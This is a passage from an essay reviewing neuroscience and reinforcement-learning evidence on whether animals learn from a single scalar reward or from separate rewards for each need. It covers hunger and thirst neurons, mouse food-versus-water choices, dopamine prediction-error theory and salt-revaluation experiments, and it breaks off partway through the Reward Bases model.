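A better argument for comparing needs on a common scale is that it saves effort. Sripada calls one version the "How else?" argument, which says that without a measure of value, storing the trade-offs between even two goods becomes prohibitively complex. Suppose hunger, thirst, food quality and water quality each have ten levels. A brain that stored the right action for every combination would need 10,000 entries. With a common scale, it would need 100 entries for how strongly to favor eating and 100 for how strongly to favor drinking, and would then compare the two values. Adding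 a third need, with ten levels of need and ten of opportunity, would raise the total to a million entries without a common scale and 300 with one.

That argument works well against a giant lookup table but less well against fixed priority or a hormonal override, which need even less storage but make worse trade-offs. Spurrett (2018) argues in *The Descent of Preferences* that natural selection can favor animals that represent the values of their options, because actions differ in so many kinds of drawback and benefit. He adds that no organism does so completely and consistently. An animal might have detailed preferences among foods and still switch between foraging and other activities without using preferences. Sripada, who defends the common currency, also treats it as an empirical claim that could be false in a given domain. Consistency alone therefore can't settle the question, and experimenters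 have to vary two needs together and observe both the animal's behavior and its brain activity.

### Neurons for hunger and thirst

Hunger and thirst depend on separate groups of neurons at an early stage of processing. AgRP neurons, named for a peptide they release, are in the arcuate nucleus of the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, and become active when the body is short of energy. The review *From Reductionism Toward Integration* reports that stimulating these neurons makes well-fed mice eat as if starved, and that adult mice that lose them stop eating and die. A separate group of neurons in the subfornical organ, a small forebrain structure, responds when the blood becomes too concentrated, and stimulating them makes mice drink.

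Betley and colleagues proposed in 2015 that activity in the hunger neurons is unpleasant when there is no food, so relief from it would be rewarding, much as in Hull's drive-reduction theory. Chen and colleagues found the same activity highly rewarding as long as food was available. The review *Obesity* contrasts the two and describes the question as still controversial.

Hunger neurons fall quiet within moments of the animal detecting food, before it has eaten anything. If relief from their activity were the whole reward, the animal would have little reason to go on eating. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* tested what remains after the firing stops by stimulating the neurons first and presenting food afterwards. Mice came to prefer flavors and foods that had followed the stimulation, and a single pairing was enough to make them later overeat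 the paired food specifically. Both accounts may be partly right, since an unpleasant state could start the search for food and a lasting positive effect could sustain the meal.

The cells that register a need may also differ from the cells that turn it into action. In *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons*, researchers recorded neural activity in mice when food came within reach. A model of need best fitted the activity of AgRP neurons, while a model of motivation best fitted a second group in the lateral hypothalamus. Separate detectors for hunger and thirst therefore don't settle whether the brain later compares the two needs on one scale.

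Hunger and thirst affect each other and other behavior. *A Single NPFR Neuropeptide F Receptor Neuron That Regulates Thirst Behaviors* reports that activating one set of neurons in fruit flies made those with plenty of water seek more and eat less. In mammals, hunger reduces growth, reproduction and sensitivity to pain, according to the review *Understanding how discrete populations of hypothalamic neurons orchestrate complicated behavioral states*. *AGRP neurons modulate fasting-induced anxiolytic effects* reports that hunger also reduces anxiety. Mice were less anxious after 24 hours without food than after 12 hours or when fed. Activating AGRP neurons, which drive hunger, made fed mice less anxious, and silencing them weakened this effect of fasting.

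These findings make it unlikely that safety always takes priority over other needs. Defensive behavior usually comes first, but *A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict* notes that animals of many species accept pain or threat to get food, mates or shelter, especially when these are scarce. The findings can't show whether a hungry mouse ventures into the open because hunger reduces its fear or because its need for food outweighs an unchanged fear. Dopamine recordings suggest that hunger also affects reward itself, since stimulating the hunger neurons raises the dopamine response to food but not to a drug or an inedible object.

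### A mouse between food and water

Aristotle asked whether a person who was equally hungry and thirsty would stay stuck between food and drink. Later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, known as Buridan's ass. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) put mice in this position hundreds of times per session.

The experimenters restricted the mice's food and water, held their heads in place and put two spouts at equal distances from the mouth, one for water and one for a salted liquid food. On two thirds of the trials, an odor signaled that both were available, and the mouse's first lick decided which it got, about five microliters at a time. On the rest, a different odor signaled no reward. The mouse kept going until it wanted neither food nor water. The salt stopped the food from quenching thirst and made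 it unattractive to a mouse that wasn't hungry. It could also have made the mice thirstier as they ate, but the amount of food a mouse took in one run did not predict how much water it took in the next.

A mouse that is both hungry and thirsty could choose between food and water in at least three ways. With a fixed priority, it would satisfy one need completely and then turn to the other. If it compared its needs, it would serve the larger one until they were equal and then alternate regularly, with some delay because food and water take time to register. If it chose at random, its choices would show no order. In 22 sessions with 15 mice, the animals chose either food or water repeatedly, then suddenly switched to a run of the other, which matched none of these patterns. When the two needs were roughly balanced, they repeated their last choice more than 90 percent of the time. The run lengths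 fitted a process with a constant chance of about 6 percent of switching at each choice, which gives an average run of about 16 choices.

Need still mattered. The thirstier a mouse was relative to its hunger, the more often it chose water, but its previous choice predicted the next one better than its needs did. Even as the opposing need grew, the chance of repeating generally stayed above 80 percent. (The researchers measured hunger and thirst by how much food and water the mouse went on to take before it stopped, so these numbers come from the same behavior that they help to explain.)

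Mice that moved freely also made long runs with sudden switches, so the runs were not a side effect of holding the head still. These mice had to press a lever on one side of a chamber and collect the reward on the other. After each reward they passed through the middle, where food and water were equally far away.

This is hard to reconcile with the simplest use of the drive formula. If the exponents are 4 and 2 and a mouse starts out lacking 200 portions each of food and water, then after it eats 16 portions of food, the next sip brings about 28 percent more reward than the next mouthful. An agent that always took the larger immediate reward would have switched to water after the first mouthful. The formula could still fit the behavior if switching carried some mental penalty, or if the mouse's choices followed the rewards only loosely. In either case, the choice must depend on something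 besides the two deficits.

Richman and colleagues recorded from the frontal and motor cortex, the basal ganglia, the thalamus, the hypothalamus and the midbrain at once, using four probes with 1,536 channels in all. In the second before each odor, when the mouse could not know whether a reward would be available, about 20 percent of the recorded neurons already carried information about what it would choose next. These neurons were spread across many regions, but those in the hypothalamus and midbrain carried more of this information than those in the cortex.

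The activity predicted the next choice equally well after a rewarded trial and after a trial with no reward on offer, so it was not just a memory of the last reward. It became less predictive just before a switch. The mouse's small movements also partly predicted its next choice, but less well than the neurons did. So the mouse had usually settled on food or water before either became available, and did not need to compare them at that point.

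The team then built a model in which the brain's goal state is a point moving over a landscape with a valley for food and a valley for water. Hunger deepens one valley and thirst deepens the other. At each moment, the point moves according to

movement = a × (pull of the slope) + b × (random push)

The mouse's choice depends on which valley the point is in when the odor arrives. While the point is in the food valley, the slope keeps pulling it back, so the mouse keeps choosing food. Sometimes a series of random pushes carries the point over the ridge, and it rolls quickly down the other side. Eating makes the food valley shallower, so the point escapes more easily. If a is too large relative to b, the animal keeps choosing the same good, and if b is too large, it switches between goods too often.

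The researchers fitted a, b and one weight, which scaled hunger and thirst relative to other needs, to the mice's choices. The model's ability to reproduce the run lengths is weak support for it, because it was fitted to those same choices. The model also correctly predicted that a mouse forced to wait longer between choices would be more likely to switch, even with no change in its needs, because the point would have had more time to wander.

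Stimulating the thirst neurons gave a more direct test. Ten seconds of stimulation sometimes made mice that were only hungry switch from food to water, and when they switched, they kept choosing water for at least ten seconds after the stimulation ended. In a separate experiment, the researchers stimulated the neurons with no odor or spouts present, so the mice had no choice to make. Brain activity still moved, on average, toward the pattern that later preceded water choices, then slowly drifted back. This shift also occurred only some of the time. Each experiment used only two mice.

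The model does not explain what produces the valleys in the brain. Richman and colleagues found no region that controlled the switches, but they sampled only a small fraction of the brain and acknowledge that they may have missed one. The task also does little to discourage a mouse from continuing to eat when it could be drinking, because it will have its fill of both food and water within the hour. The same delay could be very harmful to a mouse close to dying of thirst.

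The model has a limited common scale. Both needs shape the same landscape, and the researchers measured both in portions still to be taken, so more hunger can offset more thirst. But the scale affects how long the animal tends to stay with food or water and does not determine each choice. The common-scale claim therefore does not fit these mice well as an account of the moment of decision. The study did not test the training claim, because the mice had already learned the task and the researchers did not examine what had taught them.

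### Can pain and hunger share one reward?

Vamplew and colleagues give a different reason for denying that needs share one reward. They argue that pain is more urgent than hunger and that the body has separate systems for the two.

A single reward can make an animal respond to one need quickly and to another slowly. Suppose an animal loses 10 points a minute while it has a thorn in its paw and 1 point a minute until it has finished eating, and its only reward is the total of these penalties. Pulling out the thorn takes 1 minute and eating takes 20. If the animal pulls out the thorn first, it loses 10 points to pain and 21 to hunger, or 31 in total. If it eats first, it loses 20 to hunger and 210 to pain, or 230 in total. So it pulls out the thorn at once and eats afterwards.

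If the animal is instead so close to starving that it loses 300 points a minute from hunger, it loses 6,310 points by pulling out the thorn first and 6,210 by eating first, so eating becomes the urgent task. The reward is still one number at each moment. The animal's internal state determines urgency by setting how many points it loses for each minute of delay.

A single slow discount rate can serve both immediate and distant needs. An animal that discounted the future by 1 percent an hour would still give starvation two days away 62 percent of its full weight, and it would respond just as urgently to a thorn, because the thorn hurts now. If its concern for the future instead halved every hour, it would give that starvation almost no weight. The drawback of a slow rate is that the animal must learn about consequences that arrive days after the action that caused them, with many other events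 in between. Separate learners working over different spans of time might do this more efficiently, but a single reward can still express both needs.

A very fast response to pain also does not show that pain has its own reward. Some reactions, as Spurrett notes, start directly from a local trigger, so an animal that jerks its foot off a hot stone may not have made a choice. When an animal does choose, pain is not fully separate from hunger, which changes how rodents respond to inflammatory pain and dulls pain in people.

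One version of the time-scale argument would count against a single reward. Suppose an animal discounted food by 10 percent an hour but pain by 50 percent an hour, and could get 4 units of food by accepting 5 units of pain. If both come now, the net value is −1 and the animal refuses. If both come an hour later, the food counts for 3.6 and the pain for 2.5, so the net value is +1.1 and it accepts. Adding the same uneventful hour before either choice therefore reverses its preference. This violates Bowling and colleagues' temporal indifference condition, because the discount factor γ would have to be negative, and letting it vary with the animal's state would not help.

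An experimenter could look for such reversals by offering an animal a painful meal now or after a delay, with hunger held constant. The test would need a control because, as Spurrett points out, behavioral psychologists accept a rule that a reward's value is inversely proportional to its delay. Under that rule, preferences can reverse over time even when only one kind of good is involved. To show that pain and hunger are discounted at different rates, the experimenter would have to find a larger reversal for the painful meal than the animal's choices between small early meals and large late ones could explain.

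## Whether dopamine carries one teaching signal or several

A mouse that wavers between food and water may have learned about both from a single number. If the brain has such a number, dopamine most likely carries it. Many of the midbrain's dopamine neurons lie in the ventral tegmental area (VTA) and send branches to much of the forebrain, especially the striatum, which helps animals learn and select actions. The leading theory has long held that these neurons all broadcast the same reward prediction error. Newer recordings show large differences among them, which some critics of scalar reward cite as evidence against it.

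### One error for every listener

The theory took hold after Schultz, Dayan and Montague published an analysis of monkey recordings in 1997. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine’s link to reward* describes the experiment, in which monkeys saw a flash of light and then received a bit of apple or juice. At first, their dopamine neurons did not respond to the light and fired faster when the juice arrived. After training, the neurons fired in a burst when the light flashed instead. If the juice then did not come, their activity dipped below its usual level. Other teams later found the same pattern in rodents.

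The prediction error formula, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), produces this pattern. Suppose a light comes on without warning, a pause follows, and then the monkey gets juice worth 1. Let γ = 1, and let learning add half of each error to the value of the preceding state.

| | Light comes on | Pause begins | Juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Second trial | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| After training | +1 | 0 | 0 |
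| After training, juice withheld | +1 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial, the monkey expects nothing, so the juice causes an error of 1, which raises the value of the pause to 0.5. On the second trial, the start of the pause causes a positive error, and the error at the juice falls to 0.5. Over many trials, the error moves back to the light, where it stays because nothing predicts the light.

The anatomy of dopamine neurons suits a signal broadcast to many cells at once. The branches of one neuron can fill about a cubic millimeter of striatum, and the dopamine spreads beyond the contacts where the neuron releases it. Some learning experiments also suggest that the signal is a single number. Once an animal has learned that a light predicts food, it learns little about a tone later presented with the light, because the food no longer surprises it. This effect, known as blocking, can persist when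 the experimenter changes the reward at the same time as adding the tone, as if the two rewards were interchangeable.

The monkey experiment could not distinguish one teaching signal from several, because a neuron that responded only to errors in predicting juice would have behaved just like one that responded to errors in predicting any kind of reward.

### Dopamine neurons in a more complicated task

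In *Specialized coding of sensory, motor and cognitive variables in VTA dopamine neurons* (2019), Engelhard, Finkelstein and colleagues had twenty mice run through a virtual T-shaped maze in which white towers appeared briefly on the left and right. A mouse that turned toward the side with more towers received water, and one that turned the other way heard a tone and had to wait. The mice chose correctly about 78 percent of the time. The researchers recorded 303 dopamine neurons through a lens implanted above the VTA, using two-photon calcium imaging, which shows active cells as changes in fluorescence.

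While the mice were running past the towers, different neurons' activity varied with different things. The activity of 45 percent varied with the animal's movement, 31 percent with whether it had won water on the previous trial, 30 percent with its position, 25 percent with the towers and 23 percent with whether it was about to choose correctly. The neurons fell into five groups, each most sensitive to one of these variables, and neighbors tended to belong to the same group. Their responses to the outcome were much more alike. Some 77 percent responded to reward, most of them more strongly to water than to its absence, and every group included such neurons.

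The neurons also shared a good deal of activity that the task did not explain. A statistical model based on the mouse's behavior and surroundings accounted for about 26 percent of the variation in a neuron's activity. Adding the activity of the other neurons recorded at the same time raised this to 51 percent.

One possible reply is that the varied activity is not part of the teaching signal. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, a 2019 review, contrasts the brief, intense burst that follows a surprising reward with the slower, weaker changes that accompany behavior. The bursts are much more alike across neurons, varying "in only a single scalar parameter." Methods that record individual electrical impulses separate the two best, and calcium imaging is slower. But the review left unclear how the varied activity could arise from prediction errors, which became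 the main question after the maze experiment.

Differences among dopamine neurons could have at least three sources:

- Several predictions of one reward: the neurons draw on different information, but all of them help predict the same reward.
- Several statistics of one reward: some neurons follow a hopeful estimate of the reward and others a gloomy one.
- Several distinct rewards: different neurons respond to errors about different outcomes, such as food, water or danger, and train separate values.

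Only several distinct rewards would count directly against a scalar.

### Many predictions of a single reward

Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue for keeping objectives separate. They cite as evidence a 2024 model of the maze recordings, in which dopamine neurons carry errors specific to particular features of the situation. Nathaniel Daw and Ilana Witten, who had both worked on the original experiment, developed the model with others. Daw told The Transmitter that he had first expected the classic theory to explain the data easily.

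The model starts from the fact that no dopamine neuron receives input from the whole brain. Suppose an animal's value for its situation is a sum of contributions from many features, such as the towers it has seen and its position in the maze. If each neuron receives information about only one feature, its error is

δᵢ = r/N + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

Here Vᵢ is the contribution of feature i and N is the number of features. The reward r has no subscript because every neuron receives a share of the same reward.

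For example, suppose towers on the right contribute 1 to the value and position contributes 2. Another tower appears on the right, which raises the tower contribution to 3. With γ = 1, the tower neuron has an error of +2 and the position neuron has an error of 0. Then the mouse turns right and receives a reward worth 8, which ends the trial. Each neuron gets half of the reward, so the tower neuron's error is 4 − 3 = +1 and the position neuron's is 4 − 2 = +2. The errors add up to +2 at the tower and +3 at the reward, the same as for a single learner whose value rose from 3 to 5 before it received 8.

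The model explains why the neurons differed along the maze but responded similarly to water. It also predicts that a neuron sensitive to towers should respond more to a tower on the side that already has more of them, because that tower makes success more likely, while a tower on the other side makes the mouse less sure of its choice. When the researchers reanalyzed the recordings, they found much stronger responses to towers that confirmed the current lead. A purely visual response would not depend on which side was ahead.

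Hamidi and Deacon are therefore right that the model abandons a uniform signal, but it does not support separate objectives. Its many prediction errors come from one scalar reward, and if the striatum sums them, learning proceeds exactly as in the classic theory. The recordings could not have revealed separate objectives either, because water was the only reward in the maze. A neuron that responded only to water would have looked the same as one that responded to rewards in general.

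The errors might also stay separate when they reach the striatum, so that different regions learn from different errors. A cue should then block learning about another cue only when the two share an error signal. For example, an animal that already expects food after a light could still learn about an added tone if the tone had its own error signal, because the food would still produce an error in that signal.

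*Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, a 2025 study, describes a network of this sort. One pathway processes a visual stimulus, and another processes whatever stays the same from trial to trial, such as the tone that cues a mouse to begin. According to *Dopamine as a teaching signal*, a commentary on the study, each partial error changes only the connections in its own pathway, and the model explains why some mice get stuck temporarily at an intermediate stage of learning. The network fits the data only with more than one teaching signal, but both pathways learn to predict the same reward, so an animal that learns this way has vector feedback but a scalar reward.

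*Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* reports visual signals in dopamine neurons that project to the inner part of the upper striatum. Its discussion notes that the feature-specific model would predict these signals, although they might come from the superior colliculus, a visual center in the midbrain. Takahashi, Stalnaker and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dopaminergic prediction errors in the ventral tegmental area reflect a multithreaded predictive model* that dopamine neurons receive predictions from several threads, rather than from the single chain of moments that standard models assume. Several threads can lead to one reward, just as several features can.

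A weakness of the feature-specific model is that it can accommodate almost any response if the right features feed into it. Joshua Dudman, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that the model matches the data only qualitatively. The tower result is better evidence because the model could have failed that test.

### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

Dopamine neurons can also differ in how they respond to good and bad surprises. Suppose a cue precedes 10 drops of juice half the time and nothing the other half. A neuron whose prediction rises and falls equally readily will settle around 5 drops. If the prediction rises three times as readily as it falls, it will settle around 7.5, because three times the 2.5-drop gain equals the 7.5-drop loss. A neuron with the opposite bias will settle around 2.5.

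If 6 drops then arrive, the balanced neuron has an error of +1, the optimistic neuron −1.5 and the pessimistic one +3.5. Together, the three predictions also contain information about how much the outcomes vary. If the cue had always preceded exactly 5 drops, all three neurons would have learned to predict 5.

According to the review *Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience*, Dabney and colleagues found this pattern, known as distributional coding, in recordings of single neurons in the mouse VTA. The main evidence is that distributional models did better than the alternatives at predicting each neuron's turning point, the amount of reward at which its response switches from negative to positive.

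An animal with this system learns more than the average reward, and could use the extra information to avoid a food source that sometimes fails completely. This requires only one scalar reward, because every neuron in the example receives the same number of drops and the neurons differ only in how they use the error.

### A signal for threat

Better evidence for distinct rewards comes from the tail (rear end) of the striatum. *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli* (Menegas, Akiti and colleagues, 2018) reports that dopamine activity there increased with the novelty and intensity of a stimulus but did not track the value of rewards. When Menegas and colleagues destroyed the neurons that supply this dopamine, mice avoided new or intense stimuli less. The mice's initial reactions were normal, which suggests that these neurons help reinforce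 avoidance rather than trigger it.

Menegas and colleagues also found that mice avoided a choice that triggered artificial stimulation of dopamine axons in the tail of the striatum, whereas in the standard account a burst of dopamine after an action makes an animal more likely to repeat it. Stimulating these axons also partly restored the mice's fear of a familiar object. The team concluded that dopamine in the striatum supports at least two axes of learning, one based on value and one based on threat. Siciliano, Mills and Tye (2018) drew the same conclusion in *Double threat in striatal dopamine signaling*, a commentary published alongside the study.

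Activity in the tail does not encode reward value, whereas a sign-reversed copy of the usual error would fall when an animal got an unexpected treat. The two signals therefore have to depend on different outcomes, which counts against defending scalar reward by treating danger as negative reward.

The dopamine signals also need to be errors that train separate predictions, since a neuron that only reacts to anything new and loud would not provide a second reward. In a conference abstract on fear learning, Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues (2024) reported that dopamine neurons projecting to the tail of the striatum encode an aversive prediction error, and that animals need these neurons while acquiring a fear. This is the right kind of evidence for a separate teaching signal, though a full paper would allow a closer check.

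An animal that learns about threat and reward separately must still decide what to do when they conflict. In *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, mice had to get past a moving object to reach a reward. They failed at first and improved over later trials. Dopamine in the tail promoted avoidance even when that meant missing the reward. One group of neurons in the tail also promoted avoidance, while another group, with different dopamine receptors, helped the mice overcome the threat.

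So threat and reward jointly influence what the animal does, even if it learns about them separately. An observer might still be able to describe the resulting behavior as the pursuit of one total, as with the separate learners for food and water at the fork in the path. The threat findings therefore count more against the training claim, that one number trains the whole learning system, than against the description claim.

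They also don't show that food and water have separate teaching signals. Hamidi and Deacon cite Weber and colleagues (2025) for the finding that several independent reward pathways carry information from inside the body, upstream of dopamine. That would confirm that the body has several sources of reward, but separate pathways can still merge before they reach the dopamine neurons. They would have to merge in homeostatic reinforcement learning, where the reward for food depends on thirst as well as hunger. Researchers could decide the question by recording from the same animal, comparing errors about food with errors about water region by region, and then testing which values each error changes.

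### Errors about flavors and movements

In the closest available experiment, *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus*, Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recorded from the VTA of rats that had learned to expect a certain reward. Sometimes the researchers changed the number of drops, and sometimes only the flavor. Dopamine neurons fired more in response to extra drops, as the standard account predicts, but they also fired more when the flavor changed.

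If the rats valued both flavors equally, a single reward number can't explain the response to flavor, but the result does not establish two rewards, since both flavors could serve the same need. The error might also teach the rat which flavor to expect without changing the value of any flavor. That would fit the finding that the dopamine response depended on the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus, which represent the details of rewarding events. Other experimenters have found that bursts of dopamine help animals learn that one neutral stimulus follows another, and an error in that kind of prediction can be defined without a reward.

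The Transmitter reports that dopamine neurons projecting to the tail of the striatum also respond to action prediction errors, which support movements unconnected to threat or reward. An action prediction error measures how much an animal's action differs from what it usually does in the same situation. If a mouse turns left 90 percent of the time, a left turn produces an error of 0.1. If it turns left only 20 percent of the time, the error is 0.8 and strengthens the tendency to turn left much more. A mouse could therefore form a habit just by repeating an action. The error would be a second teaching signal, which is a problem for the claim that a single number is used for all training. But it would not give the mouse a second objective, because it does not make any outcome better than another.

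Some researchers think dopamine does not signal reward prediction errors at all. Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues propose that it marks an event as important enough for the animal to look back for its cause. If an animal repeatedly receives sugar without warning, the classic model predicts that the dopamine response will shrink, while theirs predicts that it will grow. They found that it grew, and they report that their model did better in 11 experiments. Dudman and colleagues suggest instead that dopamine sets how fast an animal learns. If either proposal is right, the number of dopamine signals is poor evidence of how many separate rewards the brain uses.

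The prediction error account still has many defenders. Joe Paton, a neuroscientist in Lisbon, told The Transmitter that adjusted versions of it can explain most of Namboodiri's data, though his group had not yet published the work. Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, concede that the original theory is "probably too simple." They think a broader notion of prediction error can deal with the main difficulties, including dopamine's response to sensory and motor features. But a dopamine response would then reveal less about reward, because it could reflect other kinds of error.

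### Does a shared error mean a shared objective?

Vamplew and colleagues argue that even if dopamine carries every prediction error in the mammalian brain, mammals do not necessarily have a single objective, because the error drives learning in many different domains. This is correct if the domains share only the chemical. Separate systems that learn about reward and threat can both use dopamine in different parts of the striatum, and evidence from the tail of the striatum suggests that they do.

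The argument fails if every learning region receives the same error at every moment and uses it to correct the same set of values. Rearranging the formula then gives r = δ − γV(s′) + V(s), so the error and the values determine a single reward on which the system is in effect training. Vamplew and colleagues may well be right that evolution would have "hard-coded" any such signal to achieve several objectives, but a scalar reward can serve many needs, as it does in homeostatic reinforcement learning.

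Their argument from the three categories of dopamine signal in Steven Byrnes's description of the brain has a similar gap. Errors about basic goals and errors about movements could both come from the same reward. The third category, supervised learning, corrects an output toward a known right answer, so it adds a teaching signal but not a reward.

A single dopamine signal could serve several objectives at different times. Jesse Goldberg and colleagues found a possible example in songbirds. Dopamine neurons in a male bird normally respond to water and to errors in his own song. According to The Transmitter, when a potential mate was answering the male's song, his neurons stopped responding to both and responded to her call instead. Perhaps courtship and thirst have separate values, and the dopamine signal serves whichever goal is active. The signal would then have to update only the active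 goal's values, or a female's call would change what the bird had learned about water. But a single reward that depends on the situation, and gives water no weight during courtship, would produce the same recordings.

An animal could also keep several sets of values and combine them before computing the error. Mahajan (2025), in *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, proposes a way for the dopamine system to do this. Part of the work concerns linear Markov decision processes, a class of problems in which an agent pays a cost for departing from its default behavior. When goals in such a problem differ only in the rewards at the end, an agent can calculate the best values for a mixture of goals from the values it has already learned for each one:

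V = log(w₁e^V₁ + w₂e^V₂)

The weights w₁ and w₂ express how much each goal currently matters. Suppose one place has a value of 3 for food and 1 for water, and another has 1 for food and 3 for water. With both weights at 1, each place has a combined value of about 3.13. If thirst raises the weight on water to 5, the first place is worth about 3.52 and the second about 4.64, so the animal heads for the second place without learning anything new.

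The formula is a soft maximum, so the larger value dominates. It suits an animal that needs to reach one of several goals, but it would undervalue a site that offers a moderate amount of both food and water. Mahajan discusses the limits of soft-maximum composition for people learning several tasks. He also simulates an agent whose belief about danger controls how it combines its values. These simulations reproduce the way animals approach and retreat from a threat, as well as the dopamine signals in the tail of the striatum.

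These simulations show only what a dopamine system could do, but they weaken the inference from a single dopamine signal to a single learner. An animal could store a separate value for each goal and still produce one error at each moment, computed from the combined value. To find out what the animal has stored, an experimenter would have to change one of its needs and see whether its behavior changes before it can relearn.

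## How learned values change when a need changes

Revaluation is a change in how much an outcome is worth to an animal. Feeding an animal until it is full makes food worth less to it, and depriving it of salt makes salt worth more. The experimenter then offers an option that the animal learned about before the change. If the animal stored only one number for each option, it has to relearn that number, but if it stored the expected food and the expected water separately, it can reweight them immediately.

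Suppose option A brings 3 units of food and no water, and option B brings 1 unit of food and 2 of water. A hungry animal gives food a weight of 1 and water a weight of 0.2, and a thirsty animal reverses the weights.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Value when hungry | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Value when thirsty | 0.6 | 2.2 |

A learner that trained while hungry and stored one value per option has 3.0 for A and 1.4 for B. When it becomes thirsty, it still chooses A, receives 0.6, and has a prediction error of −2.4. If it corrects half of each error, its value for A falls to 1.8 and then to 1.2, so it tries B on the third choice. If it corrects a tenth of each error, it chooses A eleven times before it tries B.

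The cached value can't be converted to the new weights because it doesn't record how much food and water produced it. For the hungry animal, 1.4 units of food with no water and 7 units of water with no food would also be worth 1.4, but for a thirsty animal they are worth 0.28 and 7. A learner that relies on cached values does even worse with an option that used to be unpleasant, because it avoids the option and may never discover that it has improved.

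### A lever that predicted disgusting salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with twelve rats and retractable metal levers. One lever signaled that a 9 percent salt solution, three times as salty as seawater, was about to flow through a tube into the rat's mouth. A second signaled sugar solution, and a third signaled nothing. The rats did not have to press the levers to receive the solutions. They learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes squeezing themselves against the opposite wall.

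After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency, a state these rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without salt or sugar, so the rats could not learn that salt now tasted good. The researchers scored approaches, sniffs and nibbles, and subtracted avoidance. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it and within seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They also pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not just made them more interested in all levers.

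Later that day the rats received the salt again and licked as they would for something pleasant, but tasting it did not make the lever any more attractive. Once their sodium had recovered, the lever lost much of its attraction. This loss is weaker evidence than their first approach to the lever, because the rats had been drinking a milder salt solution in the meantime and could have learned that they no longer liked it.

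A single cached number cannot explain the rats' first approach to the lever, but that doesn't mean they learned from separate rewards for salt and sugar. Robinson and Berridge think the rats remembered the sensation of saltiness, which has no fixed value, and revalued it when the lever appeared. The reward from salt itself does change sign. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the activity of rats' dopamine neurons fell below its usual level when they tasted salt in a normal state, but that after sodium depletion salt raised it higher than sugar had.

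### Rats that had to taste first

Rats do not always adjust this quickly. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine studied actions that rats perform to obtain an outcome, and argued that a rat may have to consume the outcome in its new state before it acts on the outcome's changed value. They call this incentive learning. Robinson and Berridge describe salt experiments in this tradition in which newly salt-depleted rats did not pursue actions that would have brought them salt until they had tasted salt while depleted.

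A rat in this position may know that an action brings salt, but it has no up-to-date value for salt because all its memories of the taste are unpleasant. Planning ahead does not help if the rat judges the outcome by a value it learned under the old need.

Robinson and Berridge suggest that the cue explains the difference. Their lever was a distinctive object that had always preceded salt, and the rats only had to be drawn to it. They also cite a 1968 experiment by Krieckhaus and Wolf in which sodium depletion directly increased rats' pressing of a lever paired with salt. That lever was both a cue for salt and the means of getting it, so the boundary isn't simply between cues and actions.

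Incentive learning is hard to explain if all learned values are weighted by the animal's current needs. If a rat's value for an action had a separate salt component, salt depletion should have increased the weight on that component and changed the rat's behavior before it tasted salt again. So the brain may have one system that revalues cues as soon as a need changes and another that stores a single value for each outcome until the animal tries that outcome again.

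### Changing the pull of a cue

Berridge and his colleagues explain the salt lever through incentive salience, a cue's power to attract an animal and make it want the associated reward. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the idea to two psychologists. Dalbir Bindra proposed that cues take on motivating properties of the rewards they predict, and Frederick Toates added that a cue's power depends on the animal's current state.

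Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, gave this a formula. Write W for the pull of a cue, r for the reward that the animal has learned to associate with it, and κ for the effect of the current need. The formula has two versions:

W(s) = κr + γV(s′)  or  W(s) = r + log κ + γV(s′)

When the need is the same as in training, κ equals 1 and the additive and multiplicative versions both give the ordinary learned value. Suppose a salt cue has a learned value of −1.3, nothing follows it, and depletion raises κ to 5. Multiplying the value by κ gives −6.5, which would make the cue more repulsive. Adding the natural logarithm of κ instead gives about +0.3, which would make the cue mildly attractive. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the additive version when a reward changes from bad to good, and the multiplicative version when it only becomes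 stronger or weaker.

The additive version of the model has been applied to recordings from the ventral pallidum, which relays much of the output of the brain's reward circuitry. Neurons there at first fired strongly in response to a tone that predicted sugar but not to one that predicted salt. After the rats were depleted of salt, the neurons fired at least as strongly to the salt tone as to the sugar tone, even though the rats had not yet tasted salt while depleted.

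In one experiment, two cues preceded sugar, one after the other. Amphetamine, and lasting sensitization from earlier doses, mainly strengthened the response to the second cue. The multiplicative version explains this result because κ multiplies only the reward about to arrive. With r = 1, γ = 0.9 and κ = 2, the pull of the first cue stays at 0.9 while that of the second rises from 1 to 2.

The formula describes how a cue's pull changes but omits some of what the animal must know. Zhang and colleagues say that each appetite has its own κ, which acts on the cues for that appetite's reward. The brain must therefore have recorded which reward each cue predicts. A cue for option B, which brings both food and water, would need two learned values, because no general rule can turn 1.4 into 2.2 without information about the mixture. The model also doesn't explain how the brain sets κ in a state it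 has never been in.

### Separate predictions for each need

Millidge, Walton and Bogacz (2022) proposed storing the mixture explicitly in *Reward Bases*, and Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) compared the model with data in a later paper of the same name. In their model the animal receives a separate reward rᵢ for each need, such as food or water, and learns a separate value Vᵢ from a separate error:

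δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

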